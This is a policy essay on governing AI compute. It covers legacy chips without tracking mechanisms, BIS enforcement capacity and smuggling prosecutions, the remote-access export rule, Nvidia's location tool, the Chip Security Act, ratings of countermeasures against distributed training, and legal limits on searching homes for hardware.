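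| Years since all new chips began to comply | Old share if capacity doubles every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 9% | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

The last column shows what would happen if growth slowed to half its present pace. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

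The count starts when compliant chips replace all others in production, which could be long after the law passes. Ansari cites 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms. If capacity doubled every 9 months during that time, the stock of chips without these mechanisms would grow to between 4 and about 40 times its present size. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives this as a reason to hurry and to favour mechanisms that also work on chips already in use.

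The calculation doesn't apply to gaming cards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most proposals would also exempt new gaming cards, so they would be unable to report, like older ones, and the share of gaming cards without safeguards would stay at 100 per cent.

### What the old chips can still do

Old chips can remain even as their share of computing power falls. The A100's generation, called Ampere, made up 86 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2023 and 21 per cent at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its share fell because Nvidia sold so many H100s. Ampere's absolute capacity fell by only about 2 per cent over the same period, from 8.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 operations a second.

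About 10,300 A100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three months, whether they made up 10 per cent of the world's capacity or 0.01 per cent.

Chips wear out, but estimates of how quickly differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year, based on 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, only about 40 per cent of a stock would still work after three years. But some of Titan's GPUs failed much earlier than expected, and their replacements lasted longer. At the supercomputing centre that replaced only 0.45 per cent of its A100s and H100s a year, more than 98 per cent would still work after three years. A regulator shouldn't rely on wear to remove old chips until there is better evidence from recent ones.

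Better algorithms let the same chips do more. Even at Barnett's slowest rate, threefold a year, one old chip could do work that took 27 of them three years earlier. The gain on old hardware may be smaller, because some recent improvements use number formats that older chips can't process efficiently. Still, an RTX 3090, a gaming card from September 2020, has enough memory for the 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, a stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023.

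Aarne and Petrie answer that better algorithms help everyone. They argue that whoever has the most compute will stay ahead and can use the more capable models to build defences, so regulators need only govern the frontier as it moves. This is a good argument if the worry is that a rival will overtake the leading developers. It is weaker if a particular capability is dangerous no matter who else has it, because defences must then be in use before old chips can supply that capability. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that consumer and AI computing might become harder to separate over time, and that governments might then have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

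### Buying back, registering or exempting old stock

The most promising first step is a census of chips, which Aarne and Petrie would compile from chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers. They expect it to cover a very high share of data-centre chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of them. Inspectors would then visit owners at random to check that they still had their chips and had not added them to a powerful unregistered cluster. An inspector can identify an A100 by its serial number, even though the chip can't prove its identity remotely. Perfect coverage would be much harder, partly because a government could press companies to falsify their records.

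A buy-back would remove some chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023 at roughly $12,000 each. Buying all of them at a quarter of that price would cost about $2.7 billion, which a large government could afford. But owners would sell the chips they no longer wanted, while anyone using theirs for something forbidden would keep them. A buy-back would therefore reduce the number of chips an authority has to track more than it would reduce the danger.

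Registration at resale would record old chips as they left a known owner, which is when an authority is most likely to lose track of them. It could work for data-centre chips if large operators sell them in bulk through dealers, because the authority could then regulate the dealers. It would miss any chip that was never resold. Strangers sell gaming cards to each other online for cash, and most of them would probably ignore the duty to register or never hear of it.

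Nvidia could also stop writing drivers for old chips. New programs would gradually stop working on those chips, and some owners would replace them. But the existing drivers and models would still run, and Nvidia would lose its only way to send those machines a reporting function or a security fix. A regulator that wants old machines to start reporting should therefore want Nvidia to keep supporting them.

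The last option is to exempt old chips. A complete exemption would encourage buyers to stock up before the deadline and make old data-centre chips more valuable afterwards. A rule based on clusters avoids much of this because chips of any age can count towards the limit. A laboratory could keep a few A100s unregistered, but a company that gathered 10,000 would have to declare the site.

Exempting consumer cards is probably the only realistic choice. Aarne and Petrie think recalling the existing stock would likely be impractical, in which case restricting sales of new cards wouldn't hamper malicious users much. They would exempt consumer cards provided that governments made reasonable efforts to prevent stockpiling, for example by asking distributors to document that a random sample had gone to ordinary customers. Under that arrangement, the authority would never contact the student, but it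 might contact the firm if all twenty of its cards had come from one distributor and happened to be in the sample.

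## Who can enforce the rules, and at what cost

Someone has to request the distributors' records, contact the buyers in the sample and visit the ones whose answers look suspicious. In the United States, BIS would probably do this. It already enforces export controls on AI chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products.

### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and raised that by roughly a quarter for 2026. The agency had 500 to 600 staff in the mid-2020s, only some of whom were investigators. In a 2023 CNAS study of chip smuggling, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald found that one officer was responsible for checking exports across all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

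The Chip Security Act would add very little to this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees at $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million up to 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate does not mention visiting data centres.

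As a rough estimate, if an inspector also costs $240,000 a year and completes 100 visits a year, each visit costs $2,400. In the example of the detector with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, 10,098 homes were flagged in a region of a million. Multiplying that number by $2,400 gives the cost of visiting them all, and the same calculation can be extended to the roughly 130 million households in the United States.

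| Places to visit once a year | Visits | Inspectors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW, worldwide | about 1,000 | 10 | $2.4 million |
| Flagged homes in a region of a million | 10,098 | 101 | $24 million |
| Flagged homes across the United States | 1.3 million | 13,000 | $3.2 billion |

The last figure is more than ten times the agency's whole budget, and it excludes the cost of lawyers and court time. BIS could inspect every very large data centre in the world for about 1 per cent of its current spending, if other governments let it in.

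### The cases so far

American prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases since 2025. In August 2025 they charged two people who ran a California company, ALX Solutions, with shipping H100s and RTX 4090s to China without licences. In November they charged four people in a scheme that allegedly sent about 400 A100s to China through a Florida company. The company was registered as an estate agent but, according to prosecutors, had never handled a property. In December they announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

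The published allegations are based largely on false shipping papers, bank transfers and messages between the people involved. None of these cases seems to have depended on a chip reporting its own location. The ALX case also shows that gaming cards can come to investigators' attention when they are exported. Keeping an RTX 4090 at home in California breaks no export rule, but sending one to China without the right notice or licence can be a crime.

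Investigators usually arrive late, and prosecuting the seller doesn't recover the smuggled chips. The chips often pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports them legally and then disappears, Grunewald told Transformer. He said shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

### A licence that follows the customer

A Chinese company can also use an American chip without importing it, by renting time on one in Malaysia. BIS addressed this in the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November. Under the new section 744.24 of its regulations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The rule also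 covers companies whose parent is based in one of those countries, and access through an intermediary.

Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 758 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. The firm's twenty cards have about 1 per cent of that capacity. The rule appears to cover the fastest gaming cards if enough are installed, because it applies to the processors in entry 3A090 and generally allows no licence exceptions. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together, so an operator can't get under the limit just by dividing its chips between two connected buildings.

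BIS leaves the first round of checking to the industry. It expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre investigates its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted customer needs authorisation then, even if its chips arrived years ago. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them.

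One exclusion depends on what the chips are doing. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt unless they include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). An operator claims the exclusion by filing a report. BIS has no meter that could confirm what the chips are running, and the power-based classifiers tested in 2026 did not try to separate recommenders from chatbots.

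The rule also produces something close to a partial register. US-headquartered buyers don't need the new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, provided that monthly reports list the product, quantity, total processing performance, destination and end users of each shipment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, except between approved parties.

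The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This threat may help enforcement more than extra inspectors would, since Malaysian officials, for example, can enter a data centre in Malaysia, but BIS needs their cooperation to do so.

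### Nvidia as inspector

Under Nvidia's requirement of 30 November, the manufacturer does some of the checking. "Neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if they are based outside the United States. Nvidia can then confirm the identity and location of their hardware during BIS inspections, but it has not disclosed an enforcement procedure or any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the products are still there.

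The most relevant measure of the tool's coverage is the share of foreign neoclouds' Nvidia chips that it covers. Nobody outside Nvidia can calculate this, because the company says the tool covers 100,000 GPUs but hasn't published how many of them belong to foreign neoclouds or how many Nvidia chips those neoclouds hold in total. The 100,000 GPUs are about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, but that percentage is a poor measure of coverage because the count includes other manufacturers' chips and chips inside the United States. RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), citing records released by a House committee chairman, reports that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026. That is nearly nine times the number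 of GPUs Nvidia says the tool covers, though the approvals include AMD's chips and don't show how many were delivered.

A manufacturer can persuade companies to accept inspection more easily than a government office can. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements.

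The difficulty is that Nvidia would be looking for violations by its own customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about this problem for nearly twelve hours in a closed House session on 1 December and in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Both committees asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips and is under US investigation over their possible diversion to China.

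According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged in the House session that some American AI chips had gone to China in breach of the rules, which he had previously denied. Meeks said Huang did not specifically say that Nvidia's chips were among them (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). In the Senate, Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and he promised to keep investigating Megaspeed (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026).

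In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, because some had reportedly turned up in data centres in Shanghai. She also cited reports that the Commerce Department had silenced its own investigators on the case. Neither accusation has been proven. Even an honest count shows only where the chips were on the day of the count. If the department did silence its investigators, more staff and better tools would not have helped, because officials had the evidence and chose not to pursue it.

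### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks that are now a supplier's policy. Its coverage has narrowed since senators introduced it in 2025. The original text, published by GovInfo, covered chips in entry 3A090 without mentioning data centres. Read literally, it covered the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, since both exceed 4,800 TPP. Another draft, published by the House Rules Committee, let the Commerce Secretary narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres.

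The version that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered for the House defence bill in June 2026 goes further. Under his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require security mechanisms for exports "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", or to apply the requirements to any chip in the United States. The mandate therefore excludes gaming cards, as well as the licensed hall of 5,000 data-centre GPUs if it is in the United States.

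For exported AI chips, the Secretary of Commerce could choose among on-site audits, certification by a trusted company and timed location checks, and could set different requirements for different regions. After enactment, the department would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. If the president signed the act at the end of 2026, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

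Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March extended the original's main deadline from 180 days to a year. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits need only be "periodic", which gives an owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman also objects that the act permits a record of every exported chip's location and user but does not require one. Both criticisms seem right on the wording. The June version is also weaker than the March one because its final regulations "may", rather than must, require companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

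The act has won votes easily. The House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. By July, several sources expected it in the main package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report reproduced in Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for the final defence package on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland reported that the act had changed little in the negotiations, but Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

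Chipmakers have fought the act. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He compares the act to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and he fears that buyers of AI chips will turn to Huawei in the same way. This commercial argument is serious, but the technical one has weakened, since Nvidia now requires a location tool itself. Nvidia had also privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

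### Finding chips through records and people

An authority can learn a good deal about who has AI chips without scanning buildings or networks. The most complete method is a register that follows each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. The manufacturer enters a serial number when it makes the chip. Buyer and seller both confirm each sale, so neither can invent a transfer, and someone certifies the chip's destruction at the end. At any time the authority can then calculate:

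missing chips = chips made − chips with confirmed owners − chips certified as destroyed

If the total of missing chips rose, the authority would know that something was wrong but not where to look, so it would start with the last confirmed owner of each missing chip. Some proposals add a deposit, refunded over several years to owners who keep their entries up to date. A 5 per cent deposit on a $25,000 chip would be $1,250, enough to matter to an owner with thousands of chips.

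Seller checks identify buyers. A shop or distributor asks who the customer is, who owns the company and where the hardware will go, much like the form used in Tustin for a single gaming card. These checks can catch buyers like the one in the Florida case, an estate agent with no obvious use for hundreds of A100s. They work less well against a shell company with a plausible business.

Banks and auditors can look for the money spent on hardware. Rahman estimates that a developer training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, on small scattered sites would spend about $441 million on hardware. He thinks authorities could easily detect private purchases on that scale, even in small instalments, because they already look for bank customers who split up deposits to avoid reporting rules. But the firm's twenty RTX 5090s cost about $40,000 at their launch price,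 an amount no bank would find odd.

Employees may know more than any of these records show. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would have BIS pay people who report illegal chip exports and let them do so anonymously. It follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. Rahman wants a similar scheme for unauthorised training. Rewards need no new hardware, so they would work for A100s and other old chips that have no built-in reporting.

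Short-notice inspections can then test a suspicion. Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites under the New START treaty, up to 18 a year for each side. But those inspections took place only because both governments allowed them, and they stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### Rahman's ratings

In May 2026 Rahman rated six countermeasures against a developer who tries to train a large model across many sites, each below the registration threshold. The ratings assume that a government has put each countermeasure in place.

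| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB per site | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
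| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The register rates well against private groups because scattered training is inefficient and needs more chips in total, so a group would have to smuggle or make many unregistered ones. States are better able to do both, which probably explains the register's lower rating against them. Existing chips also make a register less useful, because a developer could add unregistered old chips to a training run on registered new ones.

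The same inefficiency also makes whistleblowing more likely. The Llama-sized run would need 625 sites, and somebody has to install and repair the machines at each one. Every extra worker is another person who might report the run. A US reward for reporting is much less useful to an employee of a foreign government who could never safely collect it.

The memory limit makes both methods stronger. In Rahman's model, it forces the developer to run about five times as many sites to train an AI model of the same quality, and raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to roughly $46 million. Inspections get a middling rating in both columns. Evidence from one site could expose the rest, but a well-designed run can continue after losing a site, so inspectors would have to visit many at once.

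Internet monitoring fails because the traffic is encrypted and each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, well below the speed of an average American home connection. The "high" rating for speed caps is odd, since Rahman also writes that governments couldn't stop a determined developer from getting a fast connection. The rating seems to refer to a cap so strict that it would cripple ordinary internet use.

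These are one researcher's judgements, and no government has tested them. They also concern only one kind of offender, a rich developer with many employees and sites. A student who runs a downloaded model alone has no staff who could inform on them, leaves no suspicious invoices, and would never reach the memory limit with one graphics card.

### When the search reaches a home

American constitutional law makes searching for small machines even harder. In 1991 a federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. In January 1992, agents in a car across the street used a thermal imager and saw that part of the roof and one wall were unusually hot. They used the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

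The Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that the thermal scan was itself a search. The government had used a device that was not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have discovered only by going inside, so it needed a warrant. Thermal cameras now cost a few hundred dollars and plug into a phone, so the "general public use" test may protect people less than it did in 2001. The Court did not raise the same objection to the use of Kyllo's electricity bills, and American police can often get such records from a private utility without a warrant.

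Smart meters reveal more than bills. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents of an Illinois city challenged their public utility for recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. The federal appeals court agreed that this was a search, because the readings could show what people were doing at home. It allowed the programme without warrants because the city was running an electricity grid, not looking for criminals. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get.

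To detect AI training, the building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville's, and regulators would use those readings for enforcement. A warrant requires probable cause. Judges don't define that as a percentage, but an alarm that is right one time in a hundred would hardly meet it.

The student's bedroom has the full protection of a home, but businesses have less. The Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, but they can get one by showing that the business was selected under a neutral inspection plan. In a few closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, inspectors may not need a warrant. A legislature could try to put licensed data centres in that category, and could make access a condition of the licence either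 way. The firm's back room would more likely fall under the *Barlow's* rule, so an inspector with a lawful plan could probably get in eventually.

Other countries set different limits on surveillance of homes. The Supreme Court of Canada decided in *R. v. Tessling* (2004) that police could fly over a house with a thermal camera without a warrant, because thermal images at the time revealed so little about what was happening inside. In *R. v. Gomboc* (2010), it accepted evidence from a device that a utility had installed at police request to record a home's electricity use in detail. Malaysian investigators fly thermal cameras over houses to find cryptocurrency miners, a practice that would be legally risky for police in the United States.

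Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, intrusions on the home and private life must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and must serve a purpose such as public safety or preventing crime. The Dutch senate refused in 2009 to make smart meters compulsory, largely over privacy. Germany's constitutional court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems in 2008, and allowed secret searches of computers only where there were concrete signs of danger to something exceptionally important, such as a person's life. Compulsory monitoring software on every gaming PC would have great difficulty meeting that standard, because almost none of the owners would be suspected of anything.

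### The general-purpose computer

Some critics think it is a mistake to try to control AI through computers. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that AI comes from processors, networks, data and software working together, so a government cannot isolate it as a separate technology and would have to govern all of them to govern AI systematically. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never be misused. He would regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models, and he warned that licensing development would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to do it.

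Their case is strongest when the aim is to control what people do with AI on ordinary machines. A model is a file of numbers, and any modern processor can do the arithmetic needed to run it. The same arithmetic sharpens the picture in a game and removes noise from a phone call. To stop one forbidden use, the authority would have to know what every capable computer was calculating, because people would move the work to any machine it didn't monitor. It would also have to stop owners from installing an operating system that didn't report their activity, and so decide which software everybody may run. Whoever controlled the monitoring system could watch journalists and political opponents as easily as criminals, and so could anyone who broke into it.

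The evidence on consumer hardware mostly supports this. Gaming cards can't attest their identity, and a downloaded model works offline. Regulators could overcome these obstacles only with the kind of control that Mueller and Howard object to.

Supporters of compute governance reply that they would regulate large clusters and leave ordinary machines unmonitored. Tax authorities examine large companies closely without following every cash payment between neighbours, and few people call that total surveillance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start at 16 H100s, and the new BIS rule starts at the equivalent of about 758 H100s. This is a good answer for training frontier models, because nobody can train one on twenty cards.

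A size threshold also lets anyone below it run any model they can obtain, and the authority will neither know nor be able to stop them. Sixteen H100s have more than enough memory to hold DeepSeek V3 at 8 bits. Preventing the misuse of a dangerous model therefore depends on whether its developer tests it properly before release, keeps the parameters secure and decides not to publish them. Once the parameters are public, a rule about large clusters can limit how many copies one operator runs, but it can't keep the model from small users.

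Regulators would also have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve if they want to keep the same capability off unregistered hardware. At Barnett's slowest rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s today would have to be about five next year and fewer than two the year after. In under three years it would reach the capacity of a PC with two RTX 5090s. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty could slow progress to 50 per cent a year, and the limit would then take about seven years to fall that far. A government that wants to keep a particular capability permanently out of private hands would therefore eventually have to regulate PCs like this, whereas one that only wants to supervise the most advanced models can leave the threshold where it is, or even raise it.
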